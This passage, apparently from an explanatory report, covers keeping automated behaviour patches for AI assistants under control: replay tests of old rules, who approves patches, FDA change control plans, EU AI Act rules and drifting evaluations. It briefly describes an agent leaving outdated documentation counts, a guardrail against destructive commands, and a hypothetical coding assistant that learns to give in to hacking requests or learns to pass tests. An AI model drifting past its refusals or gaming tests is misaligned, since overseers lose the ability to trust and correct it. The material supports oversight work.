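The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A size limit on the main rule file only moved text into other files. Pruning by hand cut the total to 11,877 words, but three weeks later it had grown to 15,122.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to see whether the old fixes still mattered, running each three times with its fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the failure did not occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix. It completed only two of the runs with the fix, and left no outdated counts in either.

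These results are weaker evidence against the old rules than they seem. One replay removed an automatic check for a punctuation mark but kept the written ban on it. In another, the agent never tried the destructive command the guardrail was meant to stop. Only one of the three replays removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule covered. The original failures also involved other models, so the newer model may not be the reason they didn't recur.

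The sample is small too. All the data come from one user, who wrote most of the fixes and chose the cases. With no failures in three runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. The 30 replays cost about $3.55, so 59 runs would cost about $7 at the same price. Most teams could afford that, although they would have to repeat the runs for each rule.

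Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary, setting a date to retest it, and replaying the original failure without the rule after each model upgrade. This suits rules about frequent mistakes, but a rule against a rare disaster may be worth keeping even after hundreds of runs without a failure, especially if it seldom blocks anything. Chakrabarti likewise advises keeping a person involved in deleting rules and excluding safety rules from automatic deletion. Removing a rule is also a behavior patch, so it needs the same tests, staged release and rollback condition as adding one.

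### Who should approve a patch

A human reviewer can notice things that automated tests miss, such as a rule that targets harmless words or an upcoming product launch that will change normal traffic. Human review also adds some independence when the same model writes and judges the patches.

But review takes time and the fault continues meanwhile, so a rule requiring approval needs someone available to give it. Hakim and colleagues ran six simulated tasks in which an online shop had changed how customers' software proves its identity. ANNEAL proposed the right repair each time and sent it for human approval because it affected logins. Nobody was there to approve it in the experiment, so the agent completed none of the six tasks. With the safeguards off, it applied the repair on the first task and completed all six. This doesn't show that the safeguards were wrong, since an attacker might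 want exactly this kind of change.

Reviewers may also approve by habit. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. These requests concern single actions, not patches, and most may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Still, someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests is likely to read the next one less closely. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi personally approved every change to the rules, and some fixes still caused faults.

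Patches are sometimes few enough for a person to review them all. Huawei's search assistant automatically applied 45 patches in a month, which someone could have reviewed in 15 hours at 20 minutes each. Making those reviews useful is harder. Examples of the assistant's behavior before and after a patch would help reviewers more than the patch's wording. A company can also occasionally include a patch it knows is bad to check whether reviewers catch it.

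The manufacturer could reserve its reviewers' time for the changes that could do the most harm:

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Two-day block on one suspicious address | Software, which notifies an engineer |
| Narrow refusal rule that passed replay | Software, within limits an engineer has set |
| Broad refusal rule, or a prompt line for all staff | An engineer |
| Permission to share something new, or a change to logins | An engineer and the owner of the data |
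| New model weights | A release team that can refuse even when the scores are good |
| Removal of a safety rule, or a change to the tests | Someone who did not propose the change |

### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law already lets regulators approve a class of changes before anyone makes them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a device once and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change normally requires a new application, but since December 2022 a manufacturer has been able to avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application.

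FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The planned changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will make them.
- **Modification protocol.** The data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users.
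- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test. If a version finds 94%, the company can't lower the pass mark and release it under the plan. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new application. If the company departs from the plan, it may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

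The changes have to be few, specific and testable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. A 2026 study found that most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

A company could write a similar plan for its own patch loop even if no law requires it. The manufacturer's plan might let software add up to ten refusal rules a month for particular file labels and recipients, if each rule passes replay and total regressions stay under a limit. Planning for an unfamiliar jailbreak would be harder because nobody knows beforehand what the patch will have to change.

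### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, this includes a change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, or a change in its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider planned them and included them in the original assessment.

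These duties do not apply yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and its AI Office was still working on them in June 2026. An automated patch loop might qualify for the exception, because the recital describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. Until the guidelines appear, a provider can't be sure whether it qualifies, or how small a prompt change has to be to avoid a new assessment.

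The manufacturer's email assistant would probably not count as high-risk. A company that builds a system to screen applicants should already be recording its patches and planning which kinds it will need, because it can use the exception only for changes that were part of the original assessment.

### Evaluations that expire

Both legal systems start from an evaluation of a particular version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that this evaluation loses its value if the model keeps learning from its users. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone objects. After six months, it may help people it would have refused at the start, even though nobody attacked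 it or decided to change it.

The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it drifts further. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. It says none of these methods is fully developed. Constant testing also has a drawback, because a model that learns from every interaction may learn to pass the tests.

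The essay is about changes to a model's weights, though it acknowledges that leading models don't yet learn this way on a large scale. It treats stored documents and memories as a lesser problem because people can delete them. But an evaluation of behavior can also become outdated while the weights stay the same. For example, Anthropic's instruction to be brief lowered Claude Code's score on one test by 3%, and an automated loop can make dozens of such changes in a month.

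Prompt and guardrail patches are at least easy to log and undo, so a company can set a drift limit for them now. Engineers could use the version that the evaluators approved as the fixed baseline in the replay tests they run to catch gradual decline. If the current system differed from that version by more than an agreed amount, the patch loop would stop releasing changes until someone evaluated the system again.
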